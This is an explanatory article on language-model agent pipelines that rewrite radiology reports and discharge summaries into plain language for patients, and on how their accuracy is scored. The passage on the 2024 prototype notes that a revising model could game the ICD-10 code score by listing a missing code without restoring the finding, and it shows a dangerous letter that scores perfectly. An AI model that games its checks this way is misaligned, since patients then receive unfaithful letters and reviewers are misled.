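# Rewriting Medical Reports for Patients with Language-Model Agents: How the Pipelines Work and How Accurate They Are

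## Why clinical reports are rewritten for patients, and how a rewrite can go wrong

Clinicians write radiology reports, discharge summaries and clinic letters for other clinicians. Patients now read them too, often on a phone and often before anyone has explained them. Since about 2022, researchers and hospitals have tried using language models to put these documents into everyday language. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text and writes new text on instruction. We call the original document the source report and the everyday version addressed to the patient the lay rewrite.

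The simplest method is single-pass rewriting, in which a model produces the letter from one prompt, with no checking step. Other systems divide the work among agents. An agent is a language-model call with its own role and instructions, whose output other steps use or criticise. One agent might draft the patient's letter, a second might compare the draft with the source report and list what is missing, and the first would then revise it. A sequence of such calls, often with tools and repeated revision, is called an agentic pipeline. It takes more time and computing than a single pass, but its builders accept this because a fluent letter can still describe the patient's condition incorrectly.

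Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a review of 38 studies, judge that radiologists in most settings have too much work to write a plain version themselves. They add that a radiologist who writes one report for both patients and colleagues might leave out a minor finding to avoid queries, or only hint at cancer by recommending a referral when a colleague needs to see the word "cancer". A separate version for patients lets the original report stay as blunt and technical as colleagues need.

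Clinical reports are also technical. *How to implement a radiologist led whole-body MRI screening program* (Kierans, Hentel and colleagues, 2026) includes the template that the program's radiologists fill in. In the template, a normal thyroid is "unremarkable", and a liver without excess fat gets the line "No signal loss on opposed phase imaging to suggest steatosis". A patient might not realize that both lines are good news.

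### How the reports reached patients

Americans have long had a legal right to their medical records, but under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, a provider could take up to thirty days to answer a request. Section 4004 of the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 prohibits "information blocking" by health care providers and the companies that make their software, as the law firm Hooper Lundy explains in *CMS and ONC finalize interoperability and information blocking rules*. The term covers practices likely to interfere with access to electronic health information. The detailed rules have applied to providers since 5 April 2021.

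Under the Act, providers must respond promptly when a patient requests results but have no duty to publish them unasked, according to *FAQ Topics* (2021) from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office in charge of the rules. Many writers, including Alabed and colleagues, describe the Act more broadly, as an order to release records immediately. ONC does consider it likely interference if an organisation holds back laboratory results "for any period of time" so that a clinician can look first. The exception for preventing harm covers only individual judgments, made by the clinician who ordered the test, about a risk to someone's life or physical safety, so it does not permit a blanket delay of several days. Many hospitals therefore release everything to the patient portal (the website or app where patients see their records) as soon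 as it is final.

In ONC's view, a patient and a provider may agree to delay a report's release. Two states, Texas and Kentucky, require a 72-hour delay before the electronic release of reports that are reasonably likely to show cancer, according to *Information blocking rules update*, a 2026 briefing from the law firm Reed Smith. The federal portal had received more than 2,500 complaints by July 2026, but no provider had been publicly penalised, according to the same briefing. A proposed federal exception would have protected providers who honour a patient's wish to wait, but the health department moved to withdraw it in December 2025, according to Reed Smith's *The rise and withdrawal of the Requestor Preferences Exception*.

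Two rules from the autumn of 2026 do not change this arrangement. ONC's October rule on health software postponed decisions on information blocking, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. A revised HIPAA rule shortens the time for answering a records request to 15 days, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026). GAO's notice to Congress, *HIPAA Privacy Rule*, gives the effective date as 19 January 2027.

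A hospital that held every report until someone had prepared and checked a plain-language version would be imposing much the kind of blanket delay that ONC warns against. The plain-language version therefore has to be ready when the report is, or the patient will read the original first.

In the UK and the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation gives patients a legal right to request a copy of their records. In England, patients can also see results on their phones through the NHS App. NHS England (2020) expects general practices to show patients with online accounts all new entries in their record, including free text, test results, and letters that hospitals send to the practice, such as outpatient letters and discharge summaries. The NHS's help page for the app, *Viewing test results*, describes access to results for tests that the practice ordered, but only "limited access" to those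 that a hospital ordered. A single patient record is scheduled to appear in the app in December 2028, according to the UK government's *Digitising the NHS*.

### How many patients read first, and what they make of it

The best American figures come from a 2024 national survey. *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals* (Richwine, Steitz and Everson, 2026) analysed the answers of 6,045 adults who had had a medical test in the past year. Of these, 58% had looked at a result in the portal before hearing from their clinician, as had 76% of those who used a portal at all. Only 28% said anyone had offered them a choice about seeing results first.

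Of the people who looked at their results first, 66% said they understood "well" or "very well" what the results showed and what they meant for their care. By comparison, 89% of people with a recent health visit said their clinicians usually or always explain things clearly. People with high digital literacy were more likely to report understanding their results (77%) than those with low digital literacy (53%).

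*Patient Viewing and Comprehension of Immediately Released Test Results* (Bather, Pagán, Lindenfeld and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher figure for looking first, 68.6%. It used the same survey, so it isn't independent confirmation, and it included only people whose clinicians had offered them online access. It also splits the third who were less sure into 26.8% who understood "fairly well" and 6.6% who understood "poorly". About 27% of people responded to the survey. The analysts weighted the answers to match the population, but people who answer long health questionnaires may still be more comfortable with medical text than those who don't.

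All of these numbers measure perceived understanding, meaning readers' ratings of their own understanding. Tested understanding, measured with questions that have right answers, can differ. A small American study of genetic tests for inherited cancer risk, *Patient experiences with hereditary cancer genetic test result release*, asked participants what their own result had been. About nine in ten answered correctly, whether they had learned it from a genetic counsellor or the portal. But of the 17 participants with a "variant of uncertain significance", a genetic change whose effect on disease nobody yet knows, 7 reported a negative result. Seventeen people is a very small sample, but lay rewrites also make the mistake of presenting an uncertain result as a negative one.

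Richwine and colleagues cite several studies since 2021 in which patients overwhelmingly preferred immediate access to their test results, though the preference was less clear for grave results. Patients also frequently wanted plain-language explanations of unfamiliar or abnormal values, and summaries showing whether a value was in the healthy range, according to the systematic review *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*. Some general practitioners in *Balancing efficiency and misinterpretation* described patients who read a result online, became uncertain and got in touch again to have it explained.

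### What a readability score measures

Nearly every study of lay rewrites reports a readability score, usually one of two. Rudolf Flesch published the Reading Ease score in 1948, and Peter Kincaid and colleagues refitted it to American school grades for the US Navy in 1975. Both use the same two averages, words per sentence and syllables per word:

Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

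Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Easier texts have higher Reading Ease scores and lower grade levels. Plain English usually scores between 60 and 70 on Reading Ease, and a grade 8 text suits an American pupil of 13 or 14.

The clinical sentence "No pulmonary embolism" has three words and nine spoken syllables, so its grade level is 0.39 × 3 + 11.8 × 3 − 15.59, or about 21, well beyond a university degree. A plain version, "There is no blood clot in your lungs," has eight words and eight syllables, so its grade level is 0.39 × 8 + 11.8 × 1 − 15.59, or about −0.7, below the first year of school. On Reading Ease, the clinical version scores −50 and the plain version 114. Comparing single sentences exaggerates the gain. A program that counted three syllables in "embolism" instead of four would put the clinical version at grade 17, which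 is one reason to apply the formulas to whole passages. The gains on whole reports are smaller but still large enough to matter. Alabed and colleagues found that rewriting lowered the grade level of CT reports by 6.2 grades on average, and of X-ray and MRI reports by about 5.

Changing "no" to "a" gives "There is a blood clot in your lungs," which describes an emergency instead of ruling one out. Both scores stay exactly the same, because the sentence still has eight words and eight syllables and neither formula measures meaning. The formulas also don't measure whether a reader knows a word, so "lobe" and "mass" count as easy because they are short, or whether the important sentence comes first or last. A good score is evidence only that a medical letter uses short words and short sentences.

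### One invented report and six ways to distort it

The following CT report is invented. No patient lies behind it, and it will serve as the running example.

> No pulmonary embolism. 6 mm right upper lobe nodule, unchanged. Indeterminate 1.8 cm left adrenal nodule, likely adenoma; adrenal-protocol CT recommended.

The doctor who ordered the scan was presumably worried about a pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking an artery in the lung, but the scan showed none. It did show two nodules, which are small rounded spots or lumps. The one in the lung looks the same as on an earlier scan. The other is on the left adrenal gland, a small hormone-producing gland above the kidney, and is "indeterminate", meaning that these images aren't enough to identify it. The radiologist thinks it is an adenoma, a benign growth, and recommends a type of CT scan used to examine that gland.

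A careful lay rewrite might run:

> There is no blood clot in your lungs. A 6 mm spot in the upper part of your right lung has not changed. There is also a 1.8 cm lump on your left adrenal gland, a small gland above the kidney. It is probably an adenoma, a growth that is not cancer, but this scan was not enough to be sure. The radiologist recommends another CT scan, of a type meant for examining this gland.

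Even this version adds information that is not in the source report, such as where the adrenal gland is. Such additions need to be judged by two standards. A rewrite is faithful if it agrees with the source report. A statement is factual if it agrees with established medical knowledge, whether or not it is in the source report. The statement that the gland lies above the kidney is factual, but a strict test of faithfulness would count it as unsupported because it is not in the source report (many papers would call it a hallucination). Hardly anyone would object to that addition. "Adrenal adenomas are common and rarely cause trouble" is also factual, but it could mislead this patient, because nobody has yet established that the lump is an adenoma.

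A rewrite can also be faithful to the report but medically wrong. If a clinic letter recommends antibiotics for a common cold, a faithful rewrite repeats the bad advice. Checking against both standards still misses some errors. If a radiologist dictated "left" for a nodule on the right, the rewrite would match the report and be consistent with medical knowledge, and only someone who checked the images would find the error.

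Each sentence below is a faulty line that a rewrite of the invented report might contain.

| Distortion | Faulty sentence | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "You have a small lump on your left adrenal gland, which is probably a benign growth." | The follow-up scan has vanished. |
| Addition | "The spot in your lung is a scar from an old infection." | The source report gives no cause. |
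| Contradiction | "There is a small lump on your right adrenal gland." | The lump is on the left. |
| Certainty shift | "The lump on your left adrenal gland is a benign adenoma." | "Indeterminate" and "likely" are gone. |
| Severity shift | "You have a serious problem with your left adrenal gland." | Nothing in the source report suggests this. |
| Misleading lay word | "You probably have a tumour on your left adrenal gland." | An adenoma is a benign tumour, but many readers take "tumour" to mean cancer. |

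Some of these mistakes are harder to catch than others. Anyone who compares the two texts will see that the side is wrong. An omission leaves no false sentence to find, so a checker who only asks whether each statement in the rewrite is true will approve the first example. To notice the missing scan, the checker has to start from the source report and look for the recommendation in the rewrite. "Tumour" is harder still to catch, because the word is correct and a pathologist would defend it, but the reader misunderstands it.

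These errors also differ in how they affect the patient. A clinically significant error is one that could change the diagnosis, the severity or what the patient does next. Leaving out the follow-up scan meets that definition, but leaving out the "6 mm" probably does not. The certainty shift is harder to classify, since the radiologist did think adenoma likely and the confident sentence will usually turn out to be right. Its harm is indirect, because a patient who has read that the lump is benign has little reason to turn up for another scan, even if the next line of the letter still recommends one.

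### Why simplifying invites these errors

Radiologists express uncertainty in single words, which are among the first to go when someone shortens a text. Cutting them also improves the text's score on readability formulas. "It is probably harmless" scores at grade 6.6, while "It is harmless" scores at grade 1.3. The difference would be smaller in a whole letter but would still favour the unhedged version, so a developer who tunes a system only for a low grade level is pushing it towards certainty shifts.

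Everyday language also has fewer degrees of certainty than clinical reports. Kierans and colleagues describe a five-step scale for reporting whole-body MRI in people with inherited cancer risk. The scale separates findings that are "highly likely" benign from those that are "likely" benign, though in conversation "probably harmless" could describe both. A patient may not need the distinction, but dropping it is a clinical judgment, and in an automatic rewrite no clinician has made that judgment.

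The terseness of the source report creates the opposite pressure, to add material. The invented report has no verbs apart from bare participles, explains no terms and offers no reassurance. A reader outside medicine needs definitions, and the model has to supply these, along with any reassurance, from its training. Both tend to describe the typical patient, so they may not fit the one receiving the letter. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* (Naidu, Muthyala and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that used Bard, an early Google chatbot, in which staff had to edit 80% of the rewrites substantially to remove speculative or overconfident statements. Bard is several generations old, so the figure doesn't show how often current models make such statements, but one would expect them from the task itself.

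A model is most likely to fill gaps in the source report where the patient most wants an answer. "Adrenal-protocol CT recommended" does not specify when the scan should happen or who will book it, because the ordering doctor is supposed to know. The patient does not know, so the model may add "Your doctor will arrange this scan for you." That may be true, but if the doctor has not noticed the recommendation, the patient will be waiting for an appointment that nobody has made.

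## A pipeline that revises its own letters: the 2024 radiology prototype and its test

If a model tends to drop, add or overstate things when it simplifies a report, one remedy is to score each draft against the source report and have the model try again. *Agentic LLM Workflows for Generating Patient-Friendly Medical Reports* (Sudarshan, Shih and colleagues, August 2024) describes a system that does this and calls it "a very early prototype". The team came from several universities, a New York high school, the company MD.ai and the radiology department of Weill Cornell Medicine, and presented the system at a hackathon of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM).

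They started partly from the trial of Bard in which staff had to edit 80% of the rewrites. They wanted a system that would do most of that checking itself before anyone saw a letter.

### How Reflexion turns a score into advice

The prototype takes its revising loop from *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), which turns feedback on a failed attempt into written advice and adds the advice to the next prompt. This does not change the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Developers usually train a model on its mistakes by adjusting the weights, which takes many examples and a lot of computing.

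In this method, an actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model reads the attempt and the score and writes a note about what went wrong and what to try next. The note goes into a memory that the actor reads before its next attempt, and the loop runs until the evaluator accepts the result. Because prompts have limited room, the memory usually holds one to three notes. Developers still use the method. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a home-automation version that keeps at most three notes.

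Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on ALFWorld, a set of text-only games about household tasks such as finding a spatula in a drawer. Their agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated attempts. Without the notes, the same agent started each failed task afresh and stopped improving after six or seven rounds. It often failed because it acted as if it were holding an object it had never picked up, and the notes eliminated almost all of these failures. In a test on questions about Wikipedia articles, the notes added 8 percentage points beyond what the model gained from seeing its previous attempt.

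In those experiments, the evaluator had good evidence of failure. For the questions, it compared each answer with the known correct one. For the games, it used a simple rule to flag an agent that kept repeating a fruitless action or took more than 30 actions. Shinn and colleagues say the method's disadvantages include its reliance on self-evaluation and the lack of any formal guarantee of success.

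A patient's letter has no single correct version to check it against, so Sudarshan and colleagues had to construct a score. The revision loop can improve a letter only in the ways this score measures.

### From the source report to the patient's letter

The score depends on ICD-10 diagnosis codes. ICD-10 is the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, the World Health Organization's catalogue of diseases, symptoms and abnormal findings, which health systems use for statistics and billing. The first three characters of a code give the category, and a fourth usually narrows it. For example, K70 is alcoholic liver disease, and K70.0 is alcoholic fatty liver.

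If a letter has kept the report's diagnoses, the reasoning goes, then someone who assigns codes to the letter should arrive at the same codes as someone who assigns them to the report. The prototype automates that comparison in six steps:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reads the source report and lists its ICD-10 codes. The developers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that the list varies as little as possible.
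2. A second call writes several letters from the report (five, for example) and lists codes for the content of each one.
3. Software looks up the codes in an ICD-10 database and compares the official descriptions with the model's.
4. For each letter, the software counts the valid codes that also appear on the report's list and divides by the number of codes on that list. The result is the letter's accuracy. It also works out the Flesch–Kincaid grade level and converts it into a readability value, which should be highest at grade 6, the level that the American Medical Association recommends for patient materials.
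5. The two values make up an overall score: 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × readability. A perfect letter would score 1.0.
6. Reflexion turns the score into written advice for the next round. After a set number of rounds, the program picks the best letter and sends it to the record server, where the patient can read it.

In one example from the paper, the source report had four codes. The single-pass letter came with two of them, and the revised letter came with all four. If both letters had perfect readability, the first would score 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65 and the second would score 1.0.

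No clinician reads the final letter before it goes to the patient. The hackathon used a test server with five sample reports, so no real patient received a letter. Sudarshan and colleagues conclude that their system cannot completely remove the need for human checking.

### The test on sixteen reports

The team ran the pipeline on 16 CT, MRI and ultrasound reports, one from the hackathon server and 15 others. The reports were 84 to 264 words long, with an average grade level of 11. For comparison, the team had GPT-4o write letters in a single pass with the same original prompt. The prompts were zero-shot, meaning they contained no example letters.

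| Measure | Single-pass letters | Pipeline letters |
|---|---|---|
| Codes matching the source report | 68.2% | 94.9% |
| Letters needing edits | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Average grade level | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Overall score | 0.320 | 0.495 |

The pipeline produced 13 letters that needed no edits, or 81%. With so few letters, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 93%, so the true rate could be only slightly above half. Only 5 of the single-pass letters needed no edits. If the two sets were independent samples, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance only about once in a hundred tries.

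It's less clear what the edits were. Sudarshan and colleagues counted any change to medical facts, codes, grammar, punctuation, tone or readability, so a misplaced comma counted as much as an omitted tumour. They criticised some single-pass letters for being unprofessional and for language that was "too juvenile", so some of the 11 letters may have needed changes only to their tone. They don't identify who judged the letters or say whether the judges knew which method had produced each one.

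The pipeline also had more attempts, because it wrote and revised several letters and the program kept the one with the highest score. Suppose a single draft has a 30% chance of matching all the codes in a report. The chance that at least one of five independent drafts does so is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, even without written advice. Shinn and colleagues allowed for this in the household games by letting their baseline agent start again after each failure. Sudarshan and colleagues made no such comparison, so their test can't separate the benefit of reflection from the benefit of choosing among many drafts.

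Choosing the best draft also inflates the 94.9% code match, because the program selected letters partly on that measure. The count of edits is better evidence in this respect, since the program didn't select on it directly.

The test used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is several generations old. We can infer little from its omission rate about how often a late-2026 model would leave something out of a letter written in a single pass.

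### Figures that conflict

According to the abstract, 25% of the single-pass letters needed no correction, which would be 4 of 16. But in the results section, 11 of 16 needed edits, which leaves 5, or 31%. The conclusion agrees with the results section. The one-letter difference barely affects the comparison.

The overall scores are more puzzling because both are lower than the contribution from accuracy alone. Accuracy contributes 0.7 × 0.682 = 0.477 to the single-pass score and 0.7 × 0.949 = 0.664 to the pipeline's, but the published overall scores are 0.320 and 0.495. The readability values must therefore have been negative, about −0.53 for the single-pass letters and −0.56 for the pipeline's. The paper does not give the scaling that would produce such values.

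On these figures, readability got slightly worse, although the authors report that it improved by 3.29%. They may have calculated that percentage by dividing the two average grade levels by the target of 6, which gives 0.608 and 0.641, a difference of 3.3 percentage points. But with those values the formula gives overall scores of about 0.66 and 0.86, far above the published ones. The authors may have used one scaling for the comparison and another for the score.

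The scaling matters because the overall score guides the revisions. Even if readability ranged from 0 to 1, the formula would sometimes score an easier letter above a more complete one. A letter that loses one of four codes but has perfect readability scores 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.825. A letter that keeps all four codes but has a readability of 0.4 scores 0.82, so the program would send the patient the letter with the missing diagnosis. If readability can fall well below zero, as the published scores imply, this could happen more often.

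Both methods also missed the developers' target of a grade 6 reading level, averaging below grade 4. The revisions raised the average by only 0.2 of a grade, so they did little to correct the style of the single-pass letters, which the developers found too childish.

### A dangerous letter with a perfect score

The larger problem is the limit on what the codes can measure. A simple test is the invented CT report from the previous section, which ruled out a clot and described two nodules. The one in the right lung was 6 mm and unchanged. The one on the left adrenal gland was indeterminate, "likely adenoma", and the radiologist recommended another CT scan for it.

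The first call could plausibly list two codes for this report, R91 ("Abnormal findings on diagnostic imaging of lung") and D35.0 (a benign growth of the adrenal gland). The absence of a clot gets no code, because the code for pulmonary embolism would mean the patient had one. The recommended scan isn't a diagnosis, so it gets no code either.

Now suppose that the second call writes this letter:

> There is no blood clot in your lungs, and the small spot in the upper part of your right lung has not changed since your last scan. You also have a common, harmless growth called an adenoma on your right adrenal gland. It needs no further tests or treatment.

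The letter puts the lump on the wrong side, calls it harmless although the radiologist was not sure, and tells the patient not to have the scan the radiologist recommended. Its codes are still R91 and D35.0, so its accuracy is 2 ÷ 2 = 1. It has 50 words, 3 sentences and 64 syllables, which gives a grade level of 0.39 × 16.67 + 11.8 × 1.28 − 15.59, or 6.0. That is the target, so readability should also be 1, and the overall score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.0.

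The careful rewrite in the previous section could match the same two codes, but its grade level is about 7 if "mm" and "cm" are counted as read aloud. It would therefore score worse than the dangerous letter under this formula.

The score does not fall if the letter includes an invented disease. Changing "no blood clot" to "a blood clot" would add I26, the code for pulmonary embolism, to the letter's list, but both of the report's codes would still be there, so the accuracy would stay at 1. The score measures recall, the share of the report's codes that also appear in the letter, regardless of how many wrong codes the letter contains. Precision, the share of the letter's codes that are correct, would be two out of three, or 0.67. Adding precision would be easy and would penalise invented diagnoses, but not invented reassurance, which has no code.

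Checking individual findings can produce a similar headline figure and still reveal such additions. Serna, Sohn and Yu (2025), in *Evaluating the Accuracy and Safety of Patient-friendly Complete Radiology Reports*, found an accuracy of 89.2% to 94.6% across three prompts, but each prompt also produced one clinically significant hallucination.

### What the codes leave out

The codes in this example don't record size or change over time. The NHS's *Chapter XVIII*, part of its online ICD-10 browser, lists both "Coin lesion" (a small round spot) and "Lung mass" under R91, with no subdivisions. The codes would therefore still match if a letter called the 6 mm nodule "a mass in your lung" or said it had doubled in size.

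The codes usually omit doubt as well. American hospitals code an inpatient's "probable" or "suspected" diagnosis at discharge as if it were confirmed, as RACmonitor's *Don't be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses* explains, although outpatient services do not follow that rule. Some systems record the missing information separately. German medical documents often add one letter to the code to show whether a diagnosis is confirmed, tentative or excluded, and another to show the left or right side, according to the Federal Ministry of Health's *ICD-Code R91*. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) prompted GPT-4o to record the side in separate columns beside the code for a set of chest X-ray reports. Sudarshan and colleagues' pipeline compared only the codes and their descriptions, though a pipeline could compare such additions too.

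More cautious coding would catch some of the errors in the dangerous letter. The first call might code the adrenal nodule as R93.5, an abnormal finding on imaging of the abdomen, because the nodule is undiagnosed. The letter states that it is an adenoma, which should still lead to D35.0, so the codes would differ and the accuracy would fall to a half. But a letter that kept the uncertainty about the nodule and left out the follow-up scan would still score 1.

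Stricter coding can also make matters worse. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) includes a radiology prompt that requires the model to quote the passage behind each code and to reject the code if the passage contains no explicit diagnosis. This is a sensible safeguard for coding, but in the letter pipeline it could leave the "likely adenoma" without any code, and a letter could then omit the lump without penalty. A letter can also omit a finding without penalty whenever the first call overlooks it. Sudarshan and colleagues assume that GPT-4o's codes are correct based on separate human checks, but they report no figures for those checks.

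The codes listed for a letter may not match its content, because the same call writes the letter and lists the codes, with the source report in its prompt. The model could leave the adrenal lump out of the letter and still list D35.0, because the lump is in the report. The revising loop adds to this risk because, when the advice is that a code is missing, adding the code to the list raises the score as much as adding the finding to the letter. Having a separate call assign the codes from the letter alone would remove this shortcut.

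Code matching can also lower the score of a faithful letter. The prototype looked up its codes in simple-icd-10, a free software library. According to PyPI's *A simple python library for ICD-10 codes*, the library contains the World Health Organization's 2019 version, and a separate library covers the American one. A University of Michigan table of codes, for example, lists R91.1, "Solitary pulmonary nodule", in the American version, while the international version has only R91. If GPT-4o assigned R91.1 to both the report and the letter, the codes would match each other but fail the database check. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, but it does acknowledge a related problem. The software looks for identical descriptions, so it can reject a correct one that is worded differently.

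*Automated vs. manual coding of neuroimaging reports via natural language processing* found only mild to moderate agreement between doctors trained in coding when they coded reports of brain and nerve imaging by hand, and less agreement on longer, more specific codes. Some of the mismatches in the single-pass letters may therefore have been different codes for the same finding.

A high code match is some evidence that the letter kept the main diagnoses, provided that the codes come from the letter. The software would have to compare the individual claims in the two texts to find errors such as the wrong side of the body or a missing appointment.

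### OpenPFx: more outputs, the same kind of measure

Later work applied the same idea to a smaller task, explaining a single finding. In *Using Few-shot Prompting of LLMs and icd-10 Codes*, Hentel, Teichman and colleagues compared a zero-shot prompt with a few-shot prompt on the 25 most common incidental findings on MRI, which are unrelated to the reason for the scan. The few-shot prompt included five explanations that people had written and edited. Both prompts used the same May 2024 version of GPT-4o as the prototype. Two of the prototype's authors, Sophie Shih and George Shih, were also on this team.

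The zero-shot explanations averaged 10.8 words in a single sentence. With examples in the prompt, the model averaged 55.8 words in three sentences, close to the 64.6 words of the human versions. The team also asked for ICD-10 codes as a check on accuracy, but their conference abstract reports only the lengths and no match rate. A zero-shot baseline can be weak, since a sentence of 11 words has little room to explain a finding. Adding a few examples produced longer explanations without any agents.

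*OpenPFx*, from October 2025, is a much larger comparison of zero-shot, few-shot, "multiple few-shot" and agentic workflows for explaining incidental MRI findings, with 407 outputs from each. It measured accuracy by agreement between ICD-10 codes and readability by Flesch Reading Ease. The agentic workflow performed best overall, with the highest accuracy and a sixth-grade reading level.

This test is large enough to answer the objection that 16 letters are too few. With 407 independent outputs, the 95% margin of error on a percentage is at most about 5 points, compared with about 22 points for 16. The margin would be wider if many outputs explained the same few findings. The design also improves on the 2024 test because it compared the agentic workflow with prompts that included examples as well as with a bare instruction. The workflow's outputs reached the sixth-grade level, which the prototype's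 letters had undershot.

Testing more outputs does not change what the codes measure. If the agentic workflow added a false reassurance to every explanation, its code match would be just as high across 407 outputs as across 16. A larger sample also does not remove the advantage of a workflow that revises its text using the same codes that decide the winner. Experiments would need to score the finished text in some other way to show whether extra agents reduce errors in general.

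The task is also easier than rewriting a report, because an explanation of one finding can't leave out a second finding or mix up the two. The explanation can be correct for the condition in general but wrong for the patient, whose report gives the finding's size and side, the comparison with earlier scans and the radiologist's recommendation.

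## Other designs: separate agents for extracting, checking and simplifying, and libraries of approved explanations

In the 2024 prototype, the same model call wrote the letter and listed the codes that decided the letter's score. Later developers have split the work among agents with narrower jobs. For example, one agent finds the facts and another puts them into everyday language. An error can still get through if the checking agent isn't given the source report, or if it runs before the error appears.

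### A check that comes before the simplifying

*LAMP-MedQA* (Johnson, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for hospitals that cannot send patient data to an outside company. It runs on two small open models that a hospital could install on its own computers, Qwen2.5-7B and the even smaller Phi-3.5-Mini. The pipeline answers a patient's question from the discharge summary in one or two sentences, rather than rewriting the whole summary.

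| Step | What it receives | What it passes on | Fault it should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The question and the discharge summary | A short answer | Irrelevant detail |
| Accuracy review | The question and the short answer | The answer, or a request to try again | An answer on the wrong topic |
| Simplification | The short answer, with glossary entries in one version | A plain-English answer | Jargon |
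| Readability check | The plain-English answer | The final text, or a request to try again | A grade level of 10 or more |

The "accuracy review" tests whether an answer is relevant to the question, not whether it is correct. Software converts the question and the answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and accepts the answer if the two lists are similar enough (at least 0.671 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). If a patient asks what happened to her clonazepam dose, "it went up" and "it went down" could both pass because both are on topic. Phi-3.5-Mini uses the discharge summary only when an answer fails, to write advice for the extractor's next attempt. The extractor gets three attempts.

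The glossary holds 1,926 entries from MedlinePlus, the US National Library of Medicine's website for patients. The simplifier picks out the jargon in the answer, software looks it up, and the simplifier rewrites the answer using the official definitions. This should make the model less likely to invent definitions, because it no longer has to supply them all from its training.

After that, no step compares the text with the discharge summary. In one example, a patient asked why the hospital had stopped some of her medicines. The extractor answered that she had developed kidney failure, "likely due to an allergic reaction". The version with the glossary changed this to "Your kidneys stopped working well because of an allergic reaction", which passed the readability check. This certainty shift happened after the last check on content. The version without the glossary kept the doubt ("might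 be from an allergy"), but no step in the pipeline required it to. A second comparison, between the final text and the discharge summary, might have caught the change.

Johnson and colleagues tested the pipeline on 200 questions about real, de-identified discharge summaries. An older model, Llama-3-70B, had written the questions and reference answers, and a physician had selected the good ones. GPT-4 then rated how closely each system's answer matched the reference answer in meaning.

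| System | Average grade level | Closeness to the reference answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one prompt | 10.91 | 3.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one prompt | 11.90 | 3.64 |
| Pipeline without either check | 8.16 | 3.48 |
| Full pipeline, no glossary | 7.24 | 3.32 |
| Full pipeline with glossary | 8.25 | 3.72 |

The pipeline's answers were clearly easier to read than GPT-5's. Extracting and simplifying in separate calls lowered the grade level from 11.90 to 8.16, and the two checks together lowered it by less than one more grade, although Johnson and colleagues credit mainly the readability check for the improvement. Removing the accuracy review alone made no significant difference to any score. GPT-5 was also at a disadvantage that the table doesn't show, because it had one attempt and its prompt, at least in the published abridged form, asked for plain English without jargon but set no target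 grade.

They attribute the pipeline's lower agreement with the reference answers to paraphrasing, since the reference answers keep more of the clinical wording. That would explain lower scores on measures that count shared words. It explains GPT-4's ratings less well, because GPT-4 was instructed to judge meaning, and the pipeline scored significantly below GPT-5 even with the glossary. The pipeline may also have left out some content, but no clinician compared the answers with the discharge summaries, so the test can't show whether it did.

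Another example shows why closeness to a reference answer is an unreliable measure of faithfulness. A patient asked what additional problem the doctors had found and what follow-up it needed. The version without the glossary described her main diagnosis, an abscess, in all three attempts, and the third went to the simplifier anyway. The version with the glossary found the right answer, a small cyst near the ovary, on its second attempt. The glossary can't have helped, because it is used only after extraction; the extractor had simply worded its first answer differently. The final text advised "another scan", and GPT-4 gave it 5 out of 5. But GPT-5 and a larger Qwen model both answered that the cyst needed follow-up if the patient was past menopause. Two models are unlikely to have invented the same qualification, so it was probably in the discharge summary. If so, the reference answer left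 it out, and the final text got a perfect score despite the same omission.

### Diagnosing a draft before correcting it

Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, publishes a plain-language summary with many of its reviews and has a detailed template for writing them. *A Multi-Agent Framework with Diagnostic Feedback for Iterative Plain Language Summary Generation* (Arias Russi, Salazar Lara and Manrique, 2025) describes a system of 14 agents that writes plain-language summaries of research instead of patients' own reports. Most of the agents read the technical abstract and write one part of the summary each, such as the background or the limitations. An assembly agent joins the parts, and an editor agent revises the result.

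An evaluator checks the draft for problems before the editor changes it. It uses an ordinary program, with no language model, to measure 18 features of the draft, such as sentence length and use of the passive, and compare each with 6,754 summaries written by people. The comparison might show, for instance, that the draft uses more passives than 90% of those summaries. This is far more specific than the single overall score in the 2024 prototype. An unusual value is only a reason to look again, because a summary may need a long technical word, provided that it explains the word.

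The evaluator also checks for unsupported statements by comparing the draft with the parts that the extracting agents wrote. If one of those agents got something in the abstract wrong, the draft will match that agent's part, and the evaluator will miss the mistake. LAMP-MedQA has the same weakness one step later, since its simplifier isn't given the discharge summary.

### Rewriting only the doubtful sentences

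Each time a model revises a whole letter, it can introduce an error into a sentence that was correct. *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) aims to limit this by finding the sentences with weak support and revising only those. It writes clinical summaries for health professionals rather than lay text, but a pipeline for patients could use the same method.

The signal comes from inside the model. As a language model writes each word, it gives a weight to every earlier word, both in the document it was given and in its own text so far. These attention weights add up to 1. Piya and Beheshti calculate the share that falls on the source document and average it over each sentence:

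score of a word = attention on the source document ÷ attention on all earlier text

A sentence with a score of 0.8 drew mostly on the patient's notes, while a score of 0.3 means the model attended more to what it had already written, which might lead it to invent a plausible continuation.

The work runs as follows:

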